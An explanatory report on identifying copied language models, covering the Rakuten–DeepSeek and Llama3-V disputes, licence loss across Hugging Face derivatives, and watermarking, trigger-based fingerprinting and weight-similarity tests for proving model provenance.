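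On the day Rakuten released its model, Coinlive reported that people had found the term "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file. DeepSeek V3 is a Chinese open-weight model. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, added that both models have 61 layers and pass lists of 7,168 numbers between layers. Rakuten says its model has 671 billion weights, the same number as DeepSeek V3.

Rakuten is much more likely to have started from DeepSeek's weights than to have trained new ones in the published design, although anyone may do that. Training 671 billion weights from nothing is very expensive, and a company that had done it would probably have advertised it. Rakuten says it fine-tuned the model, and a configuration file cannot show how much the weights changed, so KOCPC goes too far in concluding that the model is just a repackaged DeepSeek V3.

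Rakuten's failure to name DeepSeek is well supported, but it is harder to say whether Rakuten broke a licence. KOCPC reports that Rakuten removed DeepSeek's MIT licence and added a NOTICE file only after people complained, but this is a second-hand account, and the missing notice is only an allegation. The answer also depends on which version Rakuten used. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that DeepSeek had put V3's code under the MIT licence but its weights under a separate agreement.

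### How often licence terms disappear

If the allegation is true, what Rakuten did is common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models on Hugging Face whose pages listed one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). Only 171 (4.2%) came with the full text of the licence, and only 132 (3.2%) had both the text and a copyright notice. Compliance was even lower among 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, where only seven of 462 models and datasets complied. By comparison, 74% of applications on GitHub met both conditions.

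If a model's developer supplies no copyright notice, people who build on the model have none to pass on. But applications also dropped notices that developers had supplied. Across 2,104 links between a properly documented model and an application that used it, the application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 cases (5.75%). The researchers searched for the notice's own wording, so they would have missed credits phrased differently.

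*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models on Hugging Face and found that the derivative had a different licence in about 15% of them. When derivatives of Google's Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of those terms. The paper also found that derivatives' descriptions were, on average, about half as long as their parents'.

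Licence losses look even greater when models are used in applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a licence conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. Most of these conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific licence in an application with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the applications that used such models kept an AI-specific licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, put that share at 4.2%. Of the 321 applications that declared a licence and used StarCoder, a code-writing model with restrictions on use, 314 had dropped its type of licence. Permissive licences were kept through the whole chain 95.1% of the time.

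These percentages are not rates of infringement. The 35.5% depends on rules the researchers wrote for AI-specific licences. When they applied a European Union compatibility table that lacks such rules, the share of conflicts fell to 3.2%. They also compared licence labels, and an application's label normally describes its own code. If the application downloads the model from Hugging Face each time someone installs it, its developer may never have distributed the weights. The studies do show that a person who looks only at the end of the chain will seldom learn what the original developer asked for.

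They also miss people who hide their sources. Only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face name a base model. The rest include both models trained from scratch and undeclared derivatives, and the listings alone don't show which are which.

### Llama3-V

Llama3-V, a model that accepts images as well as text, was exposed as an undeclared derivative in 2024 because it could do something its makers had not trained it to do. Three developers announced it on 29 May. Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg were computer science students at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery had graduated from the University of Southern California. The model attracted worldwide attention. A commenter on Hugging Face later complained that technology sites had spread its makers' claim to have beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o for only $500.

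Within days, a user named pzc163 accused Llama3-V's developers of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest, who publish together as OpenBMB. In a post on that model's page, pzc163 showed that the two models had the same structure and configuration, and that Llama3-V's code looked like OpenBMB's with the variables renamed. The tokenizers also matched, including the special tokens that OpenBMB had defined for its own purposes.

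The makers answered that they had taken the tokenizer from an earlier OpenBMB model, MiniCPM-V 2. That model could not have been the source, because OpenBMB released it before Meta released Llama 3, and the tokenizer in Llama3-V was Llama 3's with a few additions by OpenBMB. According to pzc163, the makers then deleted the question from their GitHub project and hid the model's page on Hugging Face.

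The evidence so far showed that they had copied public files, but they could still have trained their own weights. OpenBMB therefore tested the weights and found that, after some renaming, they ran correctly in its own code. It then tested for an ability it had never announced. Its team had trained MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 to read characters from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, texts written on strips of bamboo during China's Warring States period (475–221 BC), using images the team had scanned and labelled itself and had not published.

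OpenBMB showed about 1,000 of these characters to several models that used Llama 3 as their language component and counted how often each pair gave exactly the same answer. The figure was 87% for Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 and zero for every other pair. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 made 236 mistakes and Llama3-V made 194, and 182 of these overlapped.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers, because each character has one right answer and thousands of wrong ones. By OpenBMB's figures, both models were wrong on 182 of 1,000 characters. If their mistakes had fallen at random, that number would have been about 46. Even unrelated models would share more than 46 because some characters are harder than others, but the figures also imply that the two models gave the same wrong answer on about 118 characters. Both were wrong on 182 and exactly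 one was wrong on 66, so both were right on 752, but they agreed on 870 in total.

OpenBMB also followed a GitHub user's suggestion and added random noise to its own weights. The noisy copy scored almost the same as Llama3-V. Like quantisation, such noise prevents a direct comparison of the files from revealing a copy, so someone might have used it to disguise one. OpenBMB asked whether Llama3-V's makers had done this, but nobody has shown that they did. Because the makers had taken their model down, OpenBMB posted its copy of Llama3-V so that others could repeat the tests, and noted that several thousand people had already downloaded the model.

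Sharma and Garg apologised on X on 3 June, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024), and China Daily reported that the team took down all references to Llama3-V. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes the students as admitting that "our architecture is very similar" to the Chinese model's. The tests showed more than this, because a similar architecture does not enable a model to read characters it has never seen. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, condemned the plagiarism. ModelBest's chief scientist, Liu Zhiyuan, was more forgiving. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) quotes him as saying that two of the three were only undergraduates with a long way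 ahead of them, and that admitting the mistake and making amends would be a virtue.

The ability to read the bamboo characters worked as proof because it had only one plausible source. Llama3-V's makers did not have the images, and public text would not have taught a model to make the same mistakes. Distillation could in principle have transferred the ability without the weights, but the makers would have had to show OpenBMB's model pictures of bamboo characters, and they had no reason to think of doing so. For the same reason, they could not have removed the ability before release. Cursor could easily have renamed its model, and Rakuten could have edited a line in a file. Changing a tokenizer takes more work, because the model has weights for every token in the vocabulary and would need retraining.

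OpenBMB had not planned this, and few developers will happen to have such an ability when they need one. The proof also depended on OpenBMB's word that the images had stayed private, which Shine quotes Liu confirming. Outsiders needed the images to check the result, but once a developer publishes them, other models can learn the same characters, which weakens the test for future disputes. In later disputes over the South Korean model Solar Open and Huawei's Pangu, the accusers compared the models' weights instead.

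## How does a developer embed proof of ownership in a model?

OpenBMB was lucky to have trained its model on characters that no other model could recognize. Developers can deliberately put something equally distinctive into a model before anyone else gets a copy. They can hide a pattern in the weights, train the model on a secret prompt and answer, or slightly change the wording of its output.

A developer can check for a pattern in the weights only if they can get the suspect model's files, as anyone could with Miqu. For an online service such as Composer 2, the mark has to be detectable in the model's answers.

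### Patterns in the weights

The first marks of this kind were in image classifiers. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) hid a message of several hundred bits in the weights of one layer of networks that sort small photographs into ten classes.

The layer they chose applies many small filters to the image. They averaged the filters into a single list of numbers, w, so that the order of the filters made no difference. The developer's secret key is a table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the developer multiplies each number in w by the matching number in row j and adds up the products:

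bit j = 1 if Σ X_ji·w_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Any network produces some string of bits this way, so the developer has to train the network to produce the right one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Uchida and colleagues added a second term to it:

loss = E_0(w) + λ·E_R(w)

E_0 is the ordinary loss, E_R is large when the bits come out wrong, and λ sets how much the message counts. A large network has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also contains the message. With 256 bits in a list of 576 numbers, the marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images and an unmarked one 8.04%, so the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy.

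Spreading each bit over the whole list was important. When the researchers tied each bit to a single number, the network's error rose to 8.21%, and anyone who plotted the weights would have seen from a cluster of unusually large ones that something was there. The message also has to be shorter than the list. With 2,048 bits in a list of 1,152 numbers, the error reached 8.93%. Editing a finished network without further training on images was worse still, because an edit strong enough to get every bit right raised the error to 10.57%.

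On an unrelated network, each bit is right about half the time. If the developer drew X at random without looking at the suspect network, the bits behave like independent coin tosses, and the chance that all 256 are right is about 1 in 10^77. Someone who chose X after seeing the network could extract almost any message from it, which is one reason to register the key in advance.

### The correlation score

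A simpler option for developers of language models is to add a secret list of random numbers to the finished weights. Uchida and colleagues had trouble with editing because they were squeezing 256 bits into 576 numbers. To prove ownership, a developer needs only a yes or a no, and can spread it over millions of weights by changing each one very slightly.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) takes this approach. The developer keeps the original weights private and releases a copy with the mark added. To test a suspect model, the developer subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights, multiplies each difference by the corresponding number in the mark, and adds up the products.

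To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that the developer marks n weights and adds ε·s_i to weight i. The secret numbers s_i are random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ε is the size of the mark. Someone then fine-tunes the model, which changes each weight by a further random amount of typical size σ. The difference between the suspect and the original, d_i, is now the mark plus the later change. The score is

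score = Σ s_i·d_i / (σ·√n)

In the sum on top, the mark is multiplied by itself, so its contributions are all positive and add up to about n·ε. The later changes are multiplied by unrelated random numbers, so most of them cancel out, and what remains is typically about σ·√n. Dividing one by the other gives the expected score:

expected score = (ε/σ)·√n

With 1,000,000 marked weights and a mark 1/100 the size of the later changes, the expected score is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 standard deviations. An unrelated model would score that high by chance about once in 10^23 tests. With only 10,000 marked weights, the expected score would be 1, and about one unrelated model in six would score at least that high.

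The calculated false positive rate is right only if the secret numbers are independent of the suspect model. The developer can more or less guarantee this by drawing the numbers at random and keeping them secret, and the rate is then right even if the changes to different weights are related to one another. The expected score of 10 also requires the later changes to be unrelated to the mark. This is plausible for ordinary fine-tuning, whose data has nothing to do with the mark, but not when someone is trying to remove the mark.

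Without the original weights, the test is much weaker because the suspect model's weights count as noise. If they are typically ten times as large as the later changes, the score in the example falls from 10 to about 1. The developer also has to keep the original weights private, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the mark.

The suspect's weights must also be in the original order. Someone can rearrange parts of a model without changing its answers, so the developer may first have to reorder the suspect's weights to match the original. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) includes this step in its test of the weights.

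Some methods mark particular parts of the model. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) puts its mark in the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The developer picks some rows at random, combines information from the weights with a secret key, and solves a set of equations for the values to insert in other rows. The developer then judges a suspect model's score by comparing it with the scores of random vectors, which show what chance would produce. *EmMark* (2024) is for models the developer has already quantised. It stores a string of bits by changing weights at secret positions. To check a suspect model, the developer compares those positions with the original and calculates how likely an unmarked model would be to match as many bits.

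### Triggers

An owner can check for a trigger without access to the weights. The idea comes from a security problem called a backdoor, where someone trains a network to give wrong answers to a few chosen inputs and behave normally on everything else. Adi, Baum and colleagues used backdoors to mark image classifiers in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018). They collected 100 abstract pictures, gave each a random label (one became an "automobile"), and mixed two of them into every batch of training images. The marked networks gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels. Unmarked networks did so for 7% of the pictures when there were ten classes and 1% when there were 100, roughly what guessing would achieve.

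Language models give developers far more options for this, because both the prompt and the answer can be any text. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the developer registers ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten have the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set has only 60 examples, of which 50 are ordinary instructions that keep the model from producing nonsense. Marking a model with 13 billion weights takes less than a minute on one data-centre processor.

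The method has two main versions. In one, the developer trains all the weights and later checks the mark by sending the prompts to the suspect model. In the other, the developer trains only the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers and a small private adapter. To test a suspect, the developer combines the suspect's table with the private adapter and the original model's remaining layers, then checks whether the combination answers "hedgehog". This second version damages the model less and its mark survives fine-tuning better, but the test requires part of the suspect's weights.

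### The chance of an accidental match

Suppose that a developer has ten triggers and that an unrelated model gives each registered answer with probability 0.01. If the matches are independent, the chance of exactly m of them is

C(10, m) × 0.01^m × 0.99^(10−m)

where C(10, m) is the number of ways to pick m triggers out of ten. For five matches this is 252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5, or about 2.4 in 100 million. Six or more matches are so unlikely that they hardly change the total, so the chance of five or more is also about 2.4 in 100 million.

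The result depends heavily on the 0.01 probability. If the true probability were 0.1, an unrelated model would reach five matches about once in 600 tests. Developers should measure the probability on a range of unrelated models. They should also fix the number of attempts beforehand, because a service that picks its tokens at random may eventually give almost any short answer if someone asks often enough.

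The independence assumption matters just as much. In the extreme case where an unrelated model matches either all ten triggers or none, the chance of five or more matches is 0.01. Triggers that share one answer are closer to this case than triggers with different answers, because a model that has learned to answer one strange string with "hedgehog" may do the same with others. *Instructional Fingerprinting* found some of this in its own marked models. After further fine-tuning, one of them gave the secret answer to 35.7% of prompts that only resembled the registered ones. The method is still safe in practice, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to answer nonsense with "hedgehog", but ten matches on triggers that share an answer are weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

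### Different answers for every trigger

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) gives each trigger its own answer, which a hash function determines instead of the developer. A hash function turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without running it. The developer writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the developer hashes that question followed by all ten questions and the whole list of answers, and the last byte of the output (a number from 0 to 255) selects the answer. Changing one question changes the assignment for all ten. This makes it hard to claim someone else's model by collecting ten questions with the answers it already gives and calling them triggers.

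The developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs until it gives each registered answer with a probability of at least 90%. Earlier methods overlooked the effect of system prompts, the instructions that companies running a model usually put before every user's message. When Russinovich and colleagues tried *Instructional Fingerprinting* on a Llama 3 model, a system prompt asking for courteous answers cut the probability of the registered answer to below 4%. They therefore trained their own pairs under many system prompts, with random tokens before and after the question. They also included ordinary questions on similar subjects, with the original model's answers, to keep the model's other behaviour the same.

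They count two matches out of ten as proof. In their tests, unmarked models gave the registered answer less than once in 1,000 times on average. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the test would wrongly flag 4.48 in 100,000 unmarked models. That is good enough for a single suspect, but a developer who tested 1.5 million models, about as many as Hugging Face had in 2025, would expect 67 false alarms. Requiring five matches would reduce the false positive rate to about 1 in 4 trillion, and an unaltered copy would still almost always be identified. The lower threshold is meant to catch copies that have lost most of their triggers.

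The calculation again assumes independence, which short, common answers can undermine. With ten questions and 256 possible answers, the chance that two questions receive the same answer is about one in six. A model that began every reply with that answer would then pass the two-match test. Developers can easily check for duplicate answers before they release the model.

### How many triggers fit

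Ten triggers are enough for one test but not for many. Adding more is difficult because sensible-looking prompts with random answers damage the model, while random strings are easy for a copier to filter out. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found that a Llama model with eight billion weights got significantly worse after about 256 triggers that paired English sentences with random answers.

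They solved this by using answers that already had some probability under the original model. They had a language model write ordinary English sentences as prompts. For each prompt, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the top ones that together made up 80% of the total, and picked one of the next three at random. The registered continuation is therefore sensible but uncommon, such as "and everything in between" for a sentence about majestic mountains and serene oceans. The original model gave the registered token an average probability of 0.014, so training had to change the model less than it would for a random answer. They also pulled the weights back towards the original after every training step and mixed in text written by the original model. These methods let them fit 24,576 triggers into the same model without a significant drop in its test scores.

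Plausible answers are individually weaker evidence, because unrelated models will sometimes give them too. At a probability of 0.014, the chance of five matches in ten rises from 2.4 to about 13 in 100 million. Nasery and colleagues also derive a limit that holds however closely another model resembles the original. Since the developer picks at random from k candidates, a model that played no part in the choice can match at most one time in k on average. If M is the number of triggers and m the number of matches required, then

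false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)·(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3 and ten triggers, the limit is about 1 in 7,000 even if all ten match. With 1,000 triggers, 500 matches bring it below 1 in 10^24. The independence comes from the developer's random choices, as in the correlation score, so the limit requires no assumptions about how other models behave.

Russinovich and colleagues later tested the public version of this method. All the triggers worked under an ordinary system prompt, but fewer than 10% worked under prompts such as "talk like a pirate". A different training setting raised this to about 90%, but the model no longer followed system prompts reliably. They have a competing method to promote, but their result shows that average test scores can miss a real loss of quality.

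### Teaching a model to forget

In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual approach by training the model not to give answers it would otherwise give. They had GPT-4 write 500 ordinary questions, asked the model each one three times, and kept the 100 it answered most confidently. Then they trained an adapter to make those 100 answers extremely unlikely, using nine ordinary examples for every question to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. A question counts as a match if the suspect model gives the old answer a probability below 0.001. If the suspect model's operator doesn't reveal probabilities, the developer can instead check that the model's reply shares almost no wording with the old answer.

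The advantage is that a copier has no strange prompts to filter and no fixed reply to search for. But a missing answer is weaker evidence than an unlikely one, since a model may also fail to give a particular answer because it never learned the fact, words it differently, or refuses to reply. A broken model that produced only gibberish would pass the test on wording. *ForgetMark* reduces the risk by choosing questions that other models tend to answer too, and reports almost no false positives on the models it used to set its thresholds. On questions chosen this way, an unrelated Llama model gave the registered answers an average probability of 0.384, far above the threshold, but an average does not show how many individual questions fell below it. The developer would at least need to show that the suspect model can answer comparable questions outside the registered set.

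| Method | Triggers | What the test requires | Reported cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 100 pictures | Answers | With 100 classes, accuracy fell from 74.01% to about 73.6%; with ten, it rose slightly |
| *Instructional Fingerprinting* | 10 | Answers, or the suspect's token table for the adapter version | Little for the adapter version; a clear drop when all weights were trained, which a more natural prompt reduced |
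| Russinovich and colleagues | 10 | Answers | Falls of less than 1.5% on most tests, but up to 6.2% on school mathematics |
| Nasery and colleagues | Up to 24,576 | Answers | No significant drop in average test scores |
| *ForgetMark* | 100 | Answers or their probabilities | Average score fell from 0.640 to 0.631, and to 0.593 with 200 triggers |

All of these methods insert the mark by training the model. According to Liu and colleagues, newer methods edit a small part of the weights directly, which takes less compute.

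### Why showing a trigger uses it up

A trigger works only while it is secret. Once a developer demonstrates it in public, anyone who runs a copy can block the prompt, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to answer it differently. Even a private test leaves the prompt in the suspect company's logs. Nasery and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, a developer must assume that a trigger becomes public and useless after a single test.

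Each test uses up more triggers in some designs than in others. If ten triggers share one answer, a copier who learns that answer can disable all ten by filtering it out of the model's output. Russinovich and colleagues require a claimant to present the complete set of questions, so each public claim uses up the whole set. A developer with 24,576 triggers who used ten for each test could in principle run more than 2,400 tests.

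Adi and colleagues had already suggested using a separate set of triggers for each demonstration, and noted that the number of triggers is limited because too many would harm the model's accuracy. They chose their pictures and labels independently, so revealing some would give away nothing about the rest. They also outlined a cryptographic proof that lets a developer show that the triggers work without revealing them.

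Secret patterns in the weights have the same weakness. Adi and colleagues pointed out that the key used by Uchida and colleagues could prove ownership only once, since anyone who knows it can remove the mark. However, a revealed key or trigger still works on copies saved before it was revealed, so a developer has good reason to download a suspect model before making an accusation.

### Marks in ordinary answers

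The remaining approach is to mark the text the model writes in normal use, so the developer can test a suspect model without sending it unusual prompts.

The usual way to mark text is to favour a secret part of the vocabulary, called the green list, which a secret key and the preceding token select afresh at each step. The serving software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ. In terms of the formula for the model's last step, it calculates

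p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W·h + b + δ·g)

where g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for all others. The files contain W and b but not δ·g, so anyone who runs leaked weights with ordinary software calculates softmax(W·h + b), and the mark is gone. To survive a leak, it has to be in the weights.

The easiest way to do this is to add secret random numbers to b, which makes some tokens slightly more likely wherever they might occur. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* uses this method, and the developer can then detect the mark in the model's text as well as in its weights. But *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no b. If a model's design doesn't normally include b, a copier who found one would know exactly what to delete.

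*GaussMark* (2025) avoids this by adding small random numbers to a subset of the model's existing weights. No particular words become more common, so counting words will not reveal the mark. To test a piece of text, the developer calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, these changes will tend to point in the same direction as the mark. The test is a version of the correlation score that uses these changes in place of the difference between two sets of weights. If the text is unrelated to the mark, the score stays near zero. The developer needs a private copy of the model for the calculation, but only text from the suspect.

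*GaussMark* reports essentially no loss of quality. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapted the method to diffusion models, which fill in the words of a passage in varying order instead of writing from left to right, and found that its own mark was easier to detect than the adapted one for the same loss of quality. This is weak evidence about ordinary language models, for which *GaussMark* was intended.

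### Marking a single subject or language

A developer can also train a model to imitate its own marked text. Gloaguen and colleagues proposed doing this in only one area, such as answers in French, so that other users never encounter the mark. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and retests it.

The developer first applies the green-list scheme to the original model in software, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the list at each step. The developer then trains a second copy to reproduce the resulting probabilities on French text, with additional training to keep its behaviour in other languages close to normal. The developer releases this second copy, which favours green tokens in French whatever software runs it.

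To test a suspect, the developer asks it many questions in French and counts the green tokens in the answers. If there are L tokens in total and N of them are green, the score is

z = (N − 0.25·L) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × L)

An unmarked model should produce about 250 green tokens in 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 14. If a suspect model produces 350, the score is 7.3, which is very unlikely to be chance. The formula treats the tokens as independent, but similar questions often lead to the same phrases, and counting every repeat would overstate the evidence. The developer therefore counts each repeated sequence of tokens only once.

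A copier can't easily block such a test, because the questions are ordinary French and refusing them would turn away every French-speaking user. Those users are also the ones who get worse output because of the mark. Gloaguen and colleagues had reported little harm, and Hwang and colleagues found only a small fall in accuracy, from 0.64 to 0.61, on French multiple-choice and similar tests. But on 500 creative writing tasks in French, they found that the model's writing was much worse. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and another model's rating of the writing fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Gloaguen and colleagues had missed this partly because the figure they reported as perplexity was a different quantity.

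Weakening the mark lowers perplexity but makes the mark harder to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues had set δ to 4, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by about 55. With δ at 2, perplexity was still more than double that of the original model, and with δ at 1, the test no longer reliably detected the mark in altered copies.

Hwang and colleagues argue that the strong mark was unnecessary. A teacher checking one essay needs enough evidence in a single text, but a developer testing a model can ask hundreds of questions and combine the answers. They therefore favour a green token only when it already scores close to the model's first choice, so the mark never promotes an implausible word. At the same level of detectability, this produced better French on each model they tried. However, the developer has to run the suspect's answers through the original model to find where the choice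 was close. The test may also need more questions, because each answer contains less evidence.

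## Can a copy be recognised without an embedded mark?

If a developer released a model without a mark, they can only look for traces of the original training in a suspected copy. Comparing what the two models write is a poor test, because models trained on similar text learn to predict similar words. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, measured how far several models' next-token probabilities differed from those of Llama 2. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, differed more from Llama 2 than Meta's original LLaMA and a model called Amber did, even though those two had started from their own random weights. Comparing weights distinguishes derived models from independently trained ones much better.

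### Why separately trained models differ

Training begins with random weights and adjusts them little by little. Each layer of a typical language model contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit uses its own row of weights to combine the layer's inputs into a single number, then uses a column of weights to add its result to the layer's output. Swapping any two units in a layer, along with all their weights, does not change the model's answers.

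Ordinary training doesn't favour one position over another, so the random starting weights determine which unit learns which function. A second training run on the same data, with different starting weights, may produce a unit with much the same function, but almost certainly in another position. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so two unrelated layers of that size would agree on all ten positions about once in 3.6 million cases. Real layers have thousands of units and a model has dozens of layers, so a complete match by chance is far less likely.

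Fine-tuning starts from the copied weights and changes most of them only slightly, so each unit of a derivative still resembles the unit in the same position in the original. If the units of two models match position by position, the models almost certainly share a starting point.

### A false positive rate from shuffling

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. They take the corresponding table of weights from one layer of each model, with one row for each of the h hidden units. They calculate the cosine similarity between every row of the first table and every row of the second. This measures how closely two rows point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Then they find the one-to-one pairing of rows with the highest total similarity.

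If π(i) is the unit in the second model that the pairing assigns to unit i in the first, Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

r = 1 − 6·Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h·(h² − 1))

It equals 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so r will be close to zero, and statisticians know exactly how far it strays by chance. The researchers convert it to a standard score,

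t = r·√((h − 2)/(1 − r²))

and look up the p-value, which is the probability that an unrelated pair would score at least as high. With 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a t of about 10 and a p-value of about 1 in 10^23. Since the units of each layer can change places without affecting the other layers, the p-values of different layers are independent, and the researchers combine them into one.

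The same reasoning works for other measures of similarity, such as the total distance between two sets of weights. The researchers shuffle the hidden units of one model 99 times and measure the distance again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order is equivalent to a random shuffle, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the smallest distance. When it does give the smallest distance, the p-value is 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles. Earlier researchers had dismissed raw distance as unreliable because some derivatives are further from their source than unrelated models are. The shuffled copies show what distance to expect by chance for each pair, and with that comparison, distance did separate related from unrelated models.

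The p-value is valid whatever data either model learned from, as long as the first model's training treated all positions alike, which standard methods do. The second model doesn't have to meet any condition, so a developer can rely on a low p-value without trusting the company it suspects.

The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-weight Llama, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to record (below about 10^−308). One derivative, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of training since Llama 2, more than a third as much as Llama 2 itself. Comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88.

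The researchers also trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the examples. Independently trained models this similar are about the hardest to tell apart from copies, and the test did not identify them as related. The comparison stopped after 18 billion tokens of training, under 1% of Llama 2's total, so it can't rule out that such models become more alike later. But the test's false positive rate follows from the shuffling argument and does not depend on this experiment.

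They also checked Miqu. Its p-value against the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 was again too small to record, while two unrelated models of the same size scored 0.54 and 0.57. The leaked files were quantised, so the correspondence had survived the rounding. The result agrees with Arthur Mensch's statement that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, but it does not connect Miqu to Mistral, because anyone could have trained Llama 2 further.

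The test is also symmetrical, so a low p-value indicates that two models share a history but not whether the first derives from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. Determining which requires release dates or other records. The researchers' definition of shared history excludes distillation.

A copier who expects such a test can shuffle the copy's hidden units so that they no longer match the original's by position. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that does not rely on the original order. In most current models, each hidden unit has two rows of incoming weights, a "gate" row and an "up" row, and the layer multiplies their results together. A copier who moves one row has to move the other with it. The second test pairs the units of the two models twice, once by their gate results and once by their up results, and checks whether the two pairings agree.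 If the models are unrelated, the pairings should agree only by chance.

This version has no mathematically guaranteed false positive rate, but its scores for 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be. It can also compare models of different sizes, layer by layer. The researchers used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

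### Directions, responses and spectra

Other methods give a similarity score instead of a p-value.

HuRef, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, relies on the fact that the direction of a model's weights, treated as one very long list of numbers, changes little after the main training. The simplest version calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. Shuffling defeats it, so HuRef also has a version that compares products of weight tables. In the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another, the model uses two tables, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. If a copier reorders both tables with the same shuffle P, the shuffle cancels:

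(W_Q·P)·(W_K·P)ᵀ = W_Q·P·Pᵀ·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ

AWM, a 2026 method by some of the same researchers, instead tries to undo the shuffle by aligning the two models' weights before measuring their similarity.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested HuRef on seven families of models. It compared 14 source models with 56 candidates, giving 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the version of HuRef that resists shuffling matched 93.9% of the related pairs and none of the unrelated ones. Unrelated pairs scored 0.003 on average, so the threshold could have been much lower.

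*REEF* (2024), which compares how models respond internally to the same text, performed poorly in the same experiment. It gives both models 200 questions and records the list of numbers that the 18th layer produces for the last token of each. Because the lists may have different lengths in the two models, REEF checks whether questions that produce similar lists in one model also do so in the other. It measures this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, and its original threshold treats pairs scoring below 0.5 as unrelated. Tang and colleagues found that all 672 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5.

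Part of the problem is arithmetic. The usual formula for CKA includes the similarity of each question to itself, which is always high. For n questions and lists of d random numbers, the score comes out at roughly

d / (d + n)

With 200 questions and lists of 8,192 numbers, this is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. Tang and colleagues got the same figure for two unrelated sets of random numbers. A corrected formula lowered it to 0.001.

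The correction did not fix REEF, however. Seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. When the researchers replaced the models' weights with random numbers, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so much of the resemblance came from training. Models trained on similar text apparently come to organise it in similar ways. One small Qwen model was slightly more similar to a model from an earlier Qwen generation (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

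REEF's scores do distinguish somewhat between related and unrelated models, since related pairs averaged 0.889 and unrelated pairs 0.728. In Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models let REEF find about 90% of the derivatives of four source models, but only 73% and 49% for the other two. HuRef found 89% to 92% for all six. A threshold of 0.5 was too low for REEF, and nobody could have known this without scores for unrelated models.

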